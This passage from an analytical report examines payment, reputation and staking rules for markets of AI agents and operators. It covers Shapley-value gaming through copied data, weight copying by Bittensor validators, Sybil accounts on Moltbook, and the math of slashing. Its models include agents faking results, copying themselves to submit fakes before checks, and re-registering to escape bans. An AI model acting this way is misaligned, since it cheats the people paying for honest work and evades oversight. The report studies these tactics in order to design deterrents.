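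*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that whenever data has diminishing returns, a party paid by the Shapley value can earn more by submitting copies of its data. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with real images. One party held pictures of the digits 0 and 8, and the other held 2 and 8 and uploaded up to four replicas of its set. With each replica, the copier's combined pay rose and the honest party's fell.

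The Banzhaf value is a closely related measure that averages a contributor's added value over all sets of the other contributors, counting each set equally. It gives a different result for B's second account.

| Rule | A, B, C at first | A, B, C after B opens a second account |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 |
| Shapley | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 4 |
| Banzhaf | 3, 3, 4 | 1.5, 3, 4 |

Under the Banzhaf value, B gains nothing by copying, although copying still halves A's pay. The payments total only 8.5 points. If the platform scales them up to distribute the full 10 points, B receives 3.53 and copying is profitable again.

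None of the three rules protects C from a newcomer, D, who copies C's data. The Shapley and Banzhaf values would both give C and D 2 points each. Leave-one-out would give both of them nothing, so D could wipe out C's income by copying C's data. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) presents a way to stop an operator from earning more by spreading the same data over shell accounts, but it describes copying from other people as an open problem.

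### Finding copies and assigning them to an owner

The obvious remedy is to detect copies before calculating shares. Burnat and Davidson group nearly identical records, keep one representative of each group, and calculate the Shapley value of groups instead of accounts. In the example, A's and B's data becomes one group worth 6 points, however many times B uploads it.

Grouping is not enough, because the platform must still divide the 6 points among the accounts in the group. If it divides them equally, B again earns 4 because it holds two of the three accounts. Crediting each record to whoever submitted it first would remove the incentive to copy, but it would pay nothing to an agent that collected the same record independently but submitted it later. It would also treat a thief who uploaded first as the owner. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) takes a similar approach,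 giving original creators the full value of their data and later copiers only the value their copies add.

Burnat and Davidson tested several rules on an artificial classification task with eight contributors, each with 60 examples. The figures below give the attacker's total pay as a multiple of what it would have earned by being honest, averaged over 50 runs.

| Payment rule | Splits data among three accounts | Spreads near-copies over several accounts | Corrupts labels |
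|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per account | 2.40 | 2.39 | 0.98 |
| Equal pay per record | 1.00 | 1.77 | 0.98 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.26 |
| Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 | 0.57 |
| Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Shapley after grouping similar records | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.57 |

The leave-one-out figures are very uncertain, with standard errors of about 0.4. Grouping removed the profit from near-copies but had no effect on splitting, because an attacker who divides different records among three accounts leaves no copies to find. Only a version that used information about which accounts had the same owner reduced the figure for splitting to 1.00.

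An agent can earn more by splitting its data between accounts when pieces of data are worth more together than apart. Suppose a model gains 12 points only if it has both A's data and B's, so each agent earns 6. If A divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both halves, each of the three accounts earns 4, so A earns 8. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule that pays every account its exact Shapley value can prevent this. To stop it, a platform would have to know who owns the accounts or make them costly to open.

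The similarity threshold also needs care. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, near-copies of news articles scored about 0.92 and near-copies of images scored almost exactly 1, so a threshold of 0.95 caught the copied images but missed the copied articles. A threshold that is too loose merges honest contributors with one another and with the attacker. When the simulated platform wrongly merged groups at a rate of 40% and divided the money equally among accounts, the attacker earned 2.46 times its honest pay, which is worse than with no grouping. A crude filter might also discard valuable near-copies in biology, such as the record of the single amino acid change in haemoglobin that causes sickle-cell disease.

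A platform could also pay for variety. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes a measure of the "volume" that a dataset spans, which exact copies don't increase. But random noise is also varied, so the platform would need a separate check on accuracy. Burnat and Davidson also point out that the measure doesn't prevent splitting or paraphrasing.

These methods suit a few large contributions better than a stream of small ones. Platforms want mostly unique records, but Burnat and Davidson concede that grouping saves no computation in that case. As a practical compromise, a platform could pay a small fixed sum for each new record that passes a check, and occasionally value whole batches to decide which kinds of data should earn more. The Shapley calculation would then cover tens of batches instead of millions of records.

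### A running market for scraped data

Bittensor, a network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, already uses something like the first half of that compromise. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, each with its own task and up to 256 participants. Participants called miners do the task, and validators score them. Miners receive 41% of a subnet's newly issued currency, validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%. On subnet 13, called Data Universe, miners collect posts from Reddit and X.

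These miners are scripts that people run, not research agents. Macrocosmos, the company behind the subnet, tells operators in its guide *Data Universe Mining* to install a Python program and edit a settings file that lists which topics to scrape and how often. The validators are also programs that operators install and configure. An operator could have an agent choose the topics, but the basic set-up needs no language model. Subnet 13 is therefore evidence of how operators and their software fare under a payment rule, but it shows very little about how a model would respond to one.

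Validators check only samples of miners' data. According to *Validator*, a technical guide to the subnet's software, a validator asks a miner for an index of its data. It picks a block at random, favoring larger blocks, and selects some of the block's posts. It then scrapes the same posts from the original site and compares them with the miner's versions. The result changes the miner's credibility, a moving average of the share of its data that passes.

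Macrocosmos' *Data Universe Incentive Mechanism* gives the value of each block as

$$\text{block score} = \text{source weight} \times \text{topic weight} \times \text{freshness} \times \text{eligible bytes}.$$

Reddit has a source weight of 0.65 and X has 0.35. Posts more than 30 days old are worth nothing. Validators can raise the weight of topics they want in proportion to their stake, so the price partly reflects demand. The platform adds up the blocks, adds bonuses for uploading data to shared storage and for filling specific requests, and multiplies the total by credibility to the power of 2.5.

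The exponent matters because it determines whether padding pays. Suppose a miner holds genuine data worth $G$ and adds fake data until only a share $c$ of the total is genuine. If the fake data counts fully towards the raw score and credibility settles at $c$, the final score without bonuses is

$$\frac{G}{c} \times c^{2.5} = G\,c^{1.5}.$$

A miner that doubles its holdings with fakes has a credibility $c$ of 0.5 and ends up with about 35% of its honest score. If the exponent were 1, the larger volume would exactly offset the lower credibility, and padding would leave the score unchanged. But because credibility is a moving average, a miner that starts padding is overpaid until enough checks have lowered that average.

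The same exponent heavily penalizes honest mistakes. If 5% of a miner's posts fail the comparison, perhaps because their authors have since deleted them, the miner's score falls by 12%. The check also confirms only that a post exists and that the miner copied it correctly, so spam passes if it is really on Reddit. This may be good enough for a subnet that sells fresh social-media data, but a curated scientific database also needs somebody to check whether the source is right.

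### When validators copy one another

The validators need incentives too, because checking costs money. Bittensor pays them according to how closely their scores match the stake-weighted median of all validators' scores. A validator can skip the work, read the published scores, and submit the median. Copying can match the median more closely than honest checking does, since honest validators disagree a little. Bittensor acknowledges in *The Weight Copying Problem*, a guide last updated in August 2026, that many large copiers used to earn more per unit of stake than any single honest validator. The peer-prediction methods for scoring reviewers are designed to avoid rewarding this kind of agreement.

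Copying also weakens the checks on miners. If nine of ten validators copy the tenth, a miner that pads its data faces a tenth as many spot checks.

Bittensor's main defence is to encrypt the scores and reveal them later, so that a copier sees only old ones. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developer, simulated this on past data from 30 subnets by adding a copier with 5% of the stake. On five subnets, a 72-minute delay pushed the copier's return below the median validator's. Another 15 needed longer delays, up to about 23 hours. On the remaining ten, including subnet 13, no simulated delay worked.

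A delay deters copying only if the correct scores change while they are hidden. A miner with a large, reliable store of posts today will probably have one tomorrow, which may be why the method failed on subnet 13. A platform for curated records could face the same difficulty, because an agent's accuracy is unlikely to change much from day to day. Even on the 20 subnets where the delay worked, the copier earned more than 82% of the median return. Opentensor calculates that a validator earning less than that would do better to stop validating and lend its stake to someone else, so copiers still had a reason to stay.

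The simulation predates the current software. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* dates a new version of the delay to December 2024. TrustedStake, a firm that places people's stakes with validators, has since claimed that the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators is "negligible", according to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*. The firm was promoting its own service, and TAO Daily gives no measurements. Even if the claim is true, equal returns would still favour copying, because the copier saves the cost of checking.

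Planted tests address the problem more directly. Opentensor suggests, as future work, occasionally giving validators items whose true quality is already known, and penalizing failures more heavily when such tests are rarer. If skipping a check saves $1 and 5% of items are tests, the penalty for each failure must exceed $20 for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. Data cleaning suits this method because a platform can insert known errors and count how many an agent finds.

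### Does better data earn more?

Independent measurements suggest that pay on Bittensor was only weakly connected to quality. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets then active, covering March 2023 to February 2025. Miners' rewards had a correlation of typically 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, and 0.1 to 0.3 with performance. Validators' rewards had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95 with stake, and about 0.5 with performance. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake.

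These correlations don't show that stake caused the rewards, since miners who earn more also have more to stake. Lui and Sun measured performance by the network's own trust scores, which depend on validators' judgements and could reflect copying. Their data ends just before a major change to how Bittensor values its subnets. Both work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI. They propose tying rewards more closely to the trust scores, which would help only if the scores came from real checks.

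There is much less evidence on the quality of data that AI agents collect or label for a reward. Ganesan's planet search comes close, because its agents in effect labelled signals for credit, but it had no comparison group of agents working without a score. Macrocosmos publishes how subnet 13 calculates pay, and its dashboard shows 55.8 billion records, with a warning that the figures may be wrong. Neither the pay formula nor the dashboard shows whether the records are better than those an ordinary scraper would have collected.

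A platform could compare payment rules by randomly assigning operators to them and giving every operator the same database with several hundred planted errors. One group would earn a flat fee, another would earn money per accepted correction, and a third would earn the same amount per correction, minus a deduction for every correct record their agents damaged. The platform should vary the operators' actual earnings, because mentioning pay in a prompt has had little effect on models' work. It should count the remaining errors as well as the corrections, since an agent paid per correction can make many corrections while skipping all the difficult records.

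## Does reputation discipline an agent that can be copied or replaced?

An operator who opens a second account can earn more from the same data or escape a timeout after a failed test. New accounts are an even bigger problem for reputation, a record of past work that affects later opportunities. It deters cheating only if the operator has something to lose, and one who can start again under a new name may lose very little.

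### Why a good name can keep an agent honest

Economists explain the value of reputation with a repeated game. Suppose an agent with a good name makes a profit of $w$ on each attempt, and after each attempt there is a probability $\delta$ that it will make another. One fake result would earn it an extra $g$, but the platform would then find out and ban it. Honest work pays better if

$$g \le w(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots) = \frac{\delta w}{1-\delta}.$$

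With a profit of $0.20 per attempt and $\delta$ at 0.99, the agent's future profits are worth $19.80, so a fake that earns an extra $4 loses money overall. If $\delta$ is 0.9, future profits are worth only $1.80 and the fake is profitable. It is also profitable, by $0.04, if $\delta$ is 0.99 but only one fake in five is detected, because the expected loss is then $3.96.

Reputation therefore deters faking only if the agent has a long enough future, a reliable record and a lasting identity. Suppose a banned operator can return under a new name, and newcomers make $0.10 per attempt for their first 50 attempts and $0.20 after that. Being caught then costs the operator about $3.91 instead of $19.80, so the $4 fake is profitable again. If the platform paid newcomers the same as established agents, being caught would cost nothing.

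Copying an agent raises the gain from cheating. An operator who has only enough honest work for one agent can start four copies for an afternoon and submit five fakes under the same good name before anyone has checked the first. The five fakes earn $20 in total, slightly more than the name is worth. A platform can prevent this by limiting how much unchecked work one name may have outstanding. An operator can also copy a banned agent to a new account, where it has the same skill without its old record.

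Selling a name has mixed effects. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite work by Tadelis in which names pass from more skilled to less skilled owners, which makes a record less informative but not useless. The chance to sell also gives an owner who is about to leave a reason to protect the name's reputation, which would otherwise stop mattering to them in their last few attempts.

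Moving an agent to another model makes its record a poor guide to its future work, although the operator still has a reason to protect the name. An operator can also cheat by building a good record with an expensive model and then switching to a cheap one. Traxia's specification addresses this with a version history in which each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can rewrite it later without being detected. Dogah concedes that the history is only as reliable as the person who supplies it. A platform could keep one record of conduct for the operator and a separate record of quality for each model version.

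### What cheap names cost newcomers

Friedman and Resnick studied renaming in a game where a computer pairs players at random each round. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

With permanent names, players can follow a rule of cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats then gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating has no net benefit as long as no more than half the players leave each round. If players can change names freely, a cheat gains 1 and avoids the loss by returning as a newcomer, whom everyone trusts.

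Full cooperation is still possible in theory if a single defection makes everyone defect forever, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone. A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment until they have a record. Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players and a small but persistent rate of mistakes or malice, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than this arrangement.

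Suppose a newcomer's dues are one round of being exploited by an established player. The newcomer loses 1 and the other player gets 2, so the pair receives 1 in total instead of 2. If a tenth of the players are new each round, 18% of pairs include one newcomer, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.91. If 30% are new, it falls to 0.79. A research platform whose operators often replace their agents would therefore lose a lot by distrusting newcomers. But free credits and fee waivers for newcomers reduce the dues, which also makes it easier to return after a ban.

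### Moltbook's votes and accounts

In a Sybil attack, one operator uses many identities to gain votes, rewards or a fresh start. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had very little protection against this. Weidener and colleagues report that a researcher showed how one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, because the site did not limit the registration rate.

The figure of 1.5 million agents was Moltbook's own count of registrations. The security firm Wiz found a key in the website's code that gave access to the whole database, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 human owners, or an average of 88 agents each. The average would be the same if a few owners had registered most of the accounts, and it doesn't show how many agents were active. One early study that Weidener and colleagues review analysed posts and comments from only 14,490 agents, though its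 sample may have missed many others.

Riegler and Gautam's analysis of 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from Moltbook's first 72 hours found that karma had made cryptocurrency promotions highly visible. Cryptocurrency activity made up 19.3% of all content, but that figure measures what agents posted, not what the votes promoted, and it doesn't show how many votes came from operators with several accounts. Moltbook is therefore good evidence that votes can reward promotional posts and that accounts were nearly free, but weaker evidence that the free accounts caused those votes.

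An operator who wanted a good reputation on Moltbook could not have protected it. Fortune (2026) reports that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's core data. The exposed data included the agents' access tokens, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with an agent's token could edit or delete posts in that agent's name.

Moltbook required owners to verify their identity through an account on X. The site could have used this check to allow one vote per owner, but it let each owner register any number of agents.

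### How Traxia counts citations

Traxia would rate each agent with a version of the h-index, a common measure of researchers' influence. An agent's index is the largest number $h$ such that it has at least $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each. A citation counts as only 0.1 if it comes from the agent itself or from another agent linked to the same ORCID, a public identifier for a human researcher.

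| Citations to each paper | Weighted citations per paper | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from its own author | 1 | 1 |
| 10 from a ring of separate operators | 10 | 10 |
| 100 from its own author | 10 | 10 |

Dogah argues that the discount and the required ORCID mitigate Sybil citation networks. They do make self-citation harder. One new paper can cite all ten old ones, so the ring needs ten citing papers, while the lone author needs a hundred. But the ring incurs no penalty, whether it consists of colleagues trading favours or one person with several ORCIDs. The main obstacle for both the ring and the lone author is that every citing paper would have to pass Traxia's review, which ends with a human decision.

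Counting at most one citation per operator for each paper would stop the lone author, whose hundred citations would then be worth 0.1, but it would not stop the ring.

The index is also a weak deterrent because the formula has no deduction for a retraction or a failed replication. An agent that starts cheating after reaching an index of 10 keeps the 10, although the design includes separate penalties through stakes. A citation that refutes a paper counts as much as one that builds on it. The index would determine which agents can post research bounties and help decide who qualifies to give the final verdict on papers, so a successful ring could gain influence over other people's work.

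### Do language-model agents respond to reputation?

A good record helps an agent only if others treat it better because of that record. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether groups of 12 agents would learn to reward generous agents. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could give away some of their points, and the recipients got twice what the donors gave up. No two agents met twice, so a donor could benefit from giving only if other agents were later more generous to it. Each donor saw what its recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The richest half of the group survived into the next generation, and new agents received the survivors' strategies as advice. The experiment ran for ten generations.

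In the experiment, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations in three of five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved little, and GPT-4o agents gave less and less. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50 to 54% of its points on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs some minimum of initial trust, though five runs are too few to establish this. All three models are now old, and no group mixed different models.

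Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, did mix them. They had GPT-4o and five newer models play four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), the models scored 7% with no mechanism to encourage cooperation. Showing each player its partner's recent moves raised this to 32%. Adding the moves of the partner's earlier partners gave 23%, a difference within the margin of error. Repeated play with the same partner gave 59%, and contracts that attached payments to the players' moves gave 80%.

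Some of the models' behaviour doesn't fit the repeated-game argument. In one game, reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, even though future rounds then mattered less. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. All players started together, so this result doesn't show how models would treat a newcomer to an established group. If they favoured newcomers in the same way, an agent would benefit from discarding even a good reputation.

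Reputation was far more effective when agents could describe one another's conduct in words. In an experiment by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, donors paid a cost $c$ to give another agent a benefit $b$, and the two swapped between giving and receiving with new partners each time. A donor with a good name can expect help at its next turn, so cooperation can pay if

$$\gamma b \ge c,$$

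where $\gamma$ is the value today of one point in the next round. In a game with no fixed end, six of eight models never helped anyone when they had no information about past conduct. When recipients could post public comments on donors, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. Replacing the comments with a simple 1 or 0 reduced cooperation for several models, so a platform may get more from written reviews than from ratings alone.

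The reasoning models in this experiment also responded to how long the game would last. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known last round, and they cooperated more as $\gamma$ rose. Most models also did better than a pair of planted cheats who praised each other and slandered everyone else. However, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) warns that current language models judge reputations too forgivingly, and so may fail to prevent exploitation in the long run. It also finds that stable cooperation in group games requires players to stop helping as soon as one member of the group has a bad reputation.

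In the experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, Tewolde and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues, agents played for points under fixed names. These experiments show that models can respond to a reputation described in the prompt, but not whether reputation still works when a cheat can return under another name. They also provide little evidence about how reputation affects operators. Two studies of the auction site eBay, cited by Friedman and Resnick, provide some evidence about people. They suggest that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for some products, while positive comments had no clear effect.

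### Early winners and lotteries

Reputation can also reward luck. Suppose two equally good labs start with one success each, and each lab's chance of winning a new grant equals its share of past successes. After 100 grants, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, so about half the time one lab has at least 75 of the grants. If a coin toss decided each grant, the chance of a split that uneven would be less than one in a million.

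Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, and Asaria and colleagues expect it to appear in their Research City as soon as reputation affects funding. Their remedy is the lottery near the funding line, which Fang and Casadevall proposed for human science in 2016. Asaria and colleagues do not specify how wide the lottery band should be.

The lottery band has to be at least as wide as the advantage it is meant to offset. Suppose two proposals each deserve 70 points, but judges give one of them 76 because its lab is well known. If the funding line is 74 and the lottery covers scores from 72 to 76, only the well-known lab enters the lottery. Widening the band to cover 70 to 78 includes both, but it also gives a proposal that scored 70 the same chance of funding as one that scored 78.

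A lottery also weakens the incentive that reputation provides. The more grants it decides, the less a good reputation is worth, so a lab would risk its reputation by faking results for a smaller gain. On an open platform, operators could register extra labs to get more tickets.

### Identity checks, fees and liable operators

A platform can make names harder to discard by checking who registers, by charging for each name, or by holding the operator responsible for every agent it runs.

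| Measure | What it prevents | What it misses | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check, with one name per person | Mass registration and fresh starts | Borrowed identities and rings of real people | People without accepted documents, or who need anonymity |
| Registration fee | Fresh starts that gain less than the fee | Fakes that earn more than the fee | Operators with little money or low expected earnings |
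| Operator liability | Escape by copying, renaming or changing models | Front men and operators with nothing to lose | Anonymous operators, and those who can't risk a faulty agent |

Identity checks don't have to make anyone's identity public. Friedman and Resnick describe a certificate that gives each person a single name for one community, with no visible link to their real identity. Several platforms could count as one community, so that a ban from one would apply to all. Somebody would still have to verify that each applicant was a new person.

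A fee has to exceed what an operator can gain before being caught. If an operator can gain $4 from each of five fakes before then, the fee must be more than $20, which would keep out an honest operator who expected to earn $15. Friedman and Resnick prefer fees to slow registration procedures because someone else receives the fee, while time spent on forms is lost. Slow procedures are even less suitable for agents, which can use very little computing time to fill in a form or solve a puzzle like the one EinsteinArena sets at registration.

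Operator liability suits agents best because copying an agent does not create a new operator. Traxia includes a version of it, in which the human researcher linked to an agent remains responsible for its papers even after the agent is retired. For agents built on closed models, another researcher must also vouch for the agent's history and risk their own reputation on it. This could exclude newcomers who have no one to vouch for them, which would work against Dogah's aim of opening research to poorly funded institutions in Africa. Dogah also admits that an operator and a voucher who collude could still register a false history.

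A platform could combine liability with a private certificate by giving each operator one permanent name and letting it run any number of agents under that name. The agents would share one record of conduct and one vote. An operator about to leave could still exploit a high reputation, and honest operators would suffer for faults they could not have foreseen. The platform could reduce the harm to honest operators by penalizing them less if they report an agent's error before anyone else finds it.

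## When does a stake deter bad work?

An agent or its operator stakes money or reputation on a piece of work, and the platform takes some or all of the stake, which is called slashing, if the work fails a stated test. Because the platform already holds the stake, the risk of losing it can deter even an operator who plans to leave anyway and so isn't deterred by reputation.

Suppose that cheating on one submission gains $g$ and that the platform detects it with probability $p$. A detected cheat loses its stake $S$ and future earnings worth $L$. Cheating does not pay on average if

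$$g \le p\,(S+L), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad S \ge \frac{g}{p}-L.$$

With a gain of $50, a 10% chance of detection and $200 of future earnings at risk, the stake must be at least $300. At 50% detection the formula gives −$100, so the platform needs no stake because losing future earnings is enough to deter bad work. If the operator can freely return under a new name, $L$ is zero, and the necessary stake rises to $500 at 10% detection and $100 at 50%.

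Each unchecked submission needs its own stake. If an operator runs five copies of an agent under one $300 stake and each submits a fake, the operator gains $250. The platform has a 41% chance of catching at least one, so the expected loss is only about $205.

### What mistakes cost honest agents

Honest agents can lose their stakes too. If the platform wrongly slashes 2% of honest submissions, a $300 stake costs an honest agent $6 per submission on average. An agent that would otherwise make a profit of $5 per submission would do better to stop taking part. Locking up the $300 for 60 days costs about another $5 at 10% annual interest.

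Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because honesty no longer guarantees that an agent keeps its stake. If an honest submission brings the same losses with probability $e$, the condition becomes

$$g \le (p-e)(S+L).$$

| Detection rate | Stake needed with no mistakes | Stake needed with 2% mistakes | Average slashing per honest submission, with 2% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $800 | $1,467 | $29.33 |
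| 10% | $300 | $425 | $8.50 |
| 20% | $50 | $78 | $1.56 |
| 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Better detection helps honest agents far more than a larger stake does, as long as it doesn't cause more false alarms. Luo and colleagues tested a language-model check with a 78% detection rate and a 30% false-alarm rate. If every flag cost an agent its $200 of future earnings, the check would deter the $50 cheat without any stake, but an honest agent would lose an average of $60 per submission.

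### Who puts up the stake, and in what form?

An author can stake on a paper, a reviewer on a verdict, and an operator on an agent's registration. A registration stake is simple to run because the operator pays it once, but it has to cover all of the agent's unchecked submissions. In Traxia, the party that registers an agent would stake reputation for the agent's whole lifetime and lose some of it if the registration record proved materially inaccurate. This would penalise lies about the underlying model, but not bad papers.

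A money stake deters even an operator who is about to leave, but the operator must have the money to lock up, and a stake held in cryptocurrency can lose its value. If the $300 stake in the example falls to $150, the expected penalty drops from $50 to $35 and cheating becomes profitable again. A reputation stake requires no money up front, but reputation is valuable mainly because it brings future earnings, which the formula already includes as $L$. A platform that also counts reputation as $S$ is therefore counting the same penalty twice.

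When an agent owns nothing, someone else bears the loss if its stake is slashed. If the operator puts up the stake, the operator has a reason to supervise the agent. If an outside sponsor puts it up, the operator risks only the sponsor's goodwill, and the sponsor has to check the agent or charge for the risk. If an honest agent makes mistakes in 2% of its submissions and loses a $300 stake each time, the sponsor would have to charge at least $6 per submission to cover the losses. If the platform lends the stake, slashing deters nobody because the platform is only taking back its own money.

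Penalties stated in prompts have mostly not changed how language models behave, so a stake probably works by changing what operators do. An operator who could lose $300 may pay for another check before submitting.

### Traxia's stake on a paper

Traxia would let an agent stake reputation on a paper to vouch for it. The agent would lose reputation if the paper is later retracted and gain reputation if the paper's reproducibility score rises above a set threshold, in both cases in proportion to its stake. Dogah has only proposed the mechanism, so there are no results to assess.

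The design leaves a gap between the penalty and the bonus. A paper that fails to replicate earns its backers no bonus, but it costs them nothing unless somebody also retracts it. Let $w$ be the stake, $b$ and $a$ the rates of bonus and penalty, $s$ the chance of passing the reproducibility threshold and $r$ the chance of retraction. The expected gain from staking is

$$w\,(b s - a r).$$

Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of passing the threshold and a 5% chance of retraction. If the bonus and penalty rates are equal, staking gains an average of 0.25 units of reputation for each unit staked, even though the paper will probably not pass. The penalty rate would have to be ten times the bonus rate to discourage agents from backing papers with less than an even chance of passing. A penalty for failed replications would be more direct, although it would also punish backers when a replication was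 badly done.

The expected gain is also proportional to the stake. An agent that cares only about its average result should therefore stake either the maximum allowed or nothing, so the size of its stake is weak evidence of its confidence. Because the first replication counts in full, one success in a loose replication could trigger the bonus before anyone has tested the paper properly.

### Why a good reputation can tempt an agent to cash in

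A good reputation gives an agent future earnings to lose, which is the usual reason for expecting it to deter theft. It also brings in more business, which gives the agent more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) works out when the second effect is stronger, using theory and numerical solutions but no data from a running market.

In their model, an agent handles business worth $v$ in each period, an amount that grows with its average rating and the depth of its record. Honest work earns a fee of $fv$. A cheating agent takes $\theta v$, loses a stake of $kv$ and pays a fixed cost to restart with a poor reputation. Locking up the stake costs an honest agent $akv$ per period, and a dollar in the next period is worth $\beta$ dollars today. Unlike the basic condition, the model assumes that cheating is always detected.

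If reputation changes very slowly, working honestly for ever is worth $(f-ak)v/(1-\beta)$. Cheating brings in $(\theta-k)v$ immediately, plus whatever the agent can earn after restarting. The temptation to cheat therefore grows with reputation if

$$(\theta-k)(1-\beta) > f-ak.$$

Gatta and colleagues use baseline values of 0.7 for $\theta$ and 0.06 for $f$. In some of their calculations, $\beta$ is 0.9 and $a$ is 0.03. If the largest possible business is $1,000 per period, their other settings make a restart cost $50 and leave the new identity with $10 of business. The formulas then give these totals, with future earnings converted to today's value:

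| Business per period | Stay honest, no stake | Cheat and restart, no stake | Stay honest, 10% stake | Cheat and restart, 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $180 | $165 | $171 | $135 |
| $600 | $360 | $375 | $342 | $315 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | $570 | $555 |

Without a stake, the agent with $300 of business stays honest, while the two more successful agents do better by cheating. A 10% stake keeps all three honest. The table probably understates the temptation to cheat, because it assumes a restarted agent never gets beyond $10 of business. A platform where newcomers can build a record quickly would need a larger stake.

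A stake also costs honest agents money. Each dollar staked costs a cheat $1 once, but it costs an honest agent $a/(1-\beta)$ over its lifetime, or $0.30 in this example. If $a > 1-\beta$, the lifetime cost is more than $1, and a larger stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. Gatta and colleagues show that, when reputation changes very slowly, this effect is never large enough to make an honest agent cheat. Their proof assumes that locking up a dollar costs less than the fee on a dollar of business, and they leave larger locking costs for future work.

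Deterrence also depends on what happens to the agent's record after misconduct. If the platform only averages a bad rating into the old record, the agent keeps part of the reputation it exploited. Gatta and colleagues show that, with the value of future business held fixed, averaging makes cheating at least as attractive as when the agent has to start again from nothing. Their numerical solutions generally agree. A research platform that proves fraud should therefore cancel the agent's accumulated reputation instead of averaging in the bad rating.

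### Why a larger stake can reduce effort

Gatta and colleagues also examine agents that never cheat but decide how much to spend on quality. Better work improves an agent's reputation, which brings in more business. But the stake grows with the agent's business, so each extra dollar of business ties up more money. With the same values, an agent keeps 6 cents per dollar of business with no stake, 5.7 cents with a 10% stake and 4.5 cents with a 50% stake. The smaller margin makes a better reputation less valuable, so the agent has less reason to spend on quality. They prove that effort never rises as the stake grows, and they advise platforms to choose the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

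This result depends on the model's assumption that an agent forfeits its stake only for outright theft, so an agent that does poor work loses reputation but no money. If a platform slashed stakes for careless analysis, a larger stake could increase effort, as long as the platform could tell carelessness from bad luck. A stake that didn't grow with the agent's business would also leave the margin on extra business unchanged, but it might be too small to deter a very successful agent.

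### Counting the payment as part of the penalty

AME is a proposed system for sharing revenue among the people who contribute data, models and prompts to AI-generated images. It also needs computing providers to run jobs honestly. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, derive how large a provider's stake $S$ must be for a job that pays $R$:

$$\frac{S}{R} > \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(\frac{\delta\eta}{p}-\frac{L}{R}-1\right)$$

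Here $\eta$ is the cost of honest work as a share of the payment, $\delta$ is the share of that cost that cheating saves, $p$ is the chance of an audit, and $\gamma$ is the share of the stake that the system slashes. $L$ is again the value of lost future earnings. If the system slashes the whole stake, this is the basic condition with a gain of $\delta\eta R$, except for the final −1, which appears because a provider that fails an audit also loses its payment for the job.

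Withholding payment until after the check therefore works like a stake. In the $50 example, holding back a $100 payment reduces the necessary stake from $300 to $200. This is useful when an agent owns nothing, because it can still lose the withheld payment. But an agent that lives on its earnings has to wait for them.

To deter cheating, the stake must be 3.8 times the payment if honest work costs 60% of the payment, cheating saves 80% of that cost, audits cover 10% of jobs, and the provider has no future earnings to lose. Shi and colleagues recommend seven times the payment, to allow for variation between providers. In one of their simulations, this was enough in more than 99.9% of cases. In another, with a somewhat lower effective audit rate, it was enough in about 96%. When audits covered less than 5% of jobs, even a stake of 15 times the payment was enough in fewer than 99% of cases.

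Shi and colleagues also simulated 100 simple learning programs that chose between honesty and cheating for 500 rounds.

| Rule | Final share of honest choices |
|---|---|
| No audits, stakes or reputation | 1.2% |
| 10% audits with a stake | 89.1% |
| 10% audits with a stake and reputation | 95.7% |
| 100% audits with a stake | 98.8% |

The programs were not language models and learned from invented payoffs, so the table is more a check on the theory than evidence about real agents.

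In the example, lost future earnings would have to reach 3.8 times the payment before the stake could be dropped. Shi and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that providers have no incentive to cheat, even with a low stake, once those earnings are at least $\delta\eta$ times the payment. That threshold is 0.48 times the payment in the example, and at that level their own formula still requires a stake of 3.32 times the payment.

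### Numerai's staked forecasts

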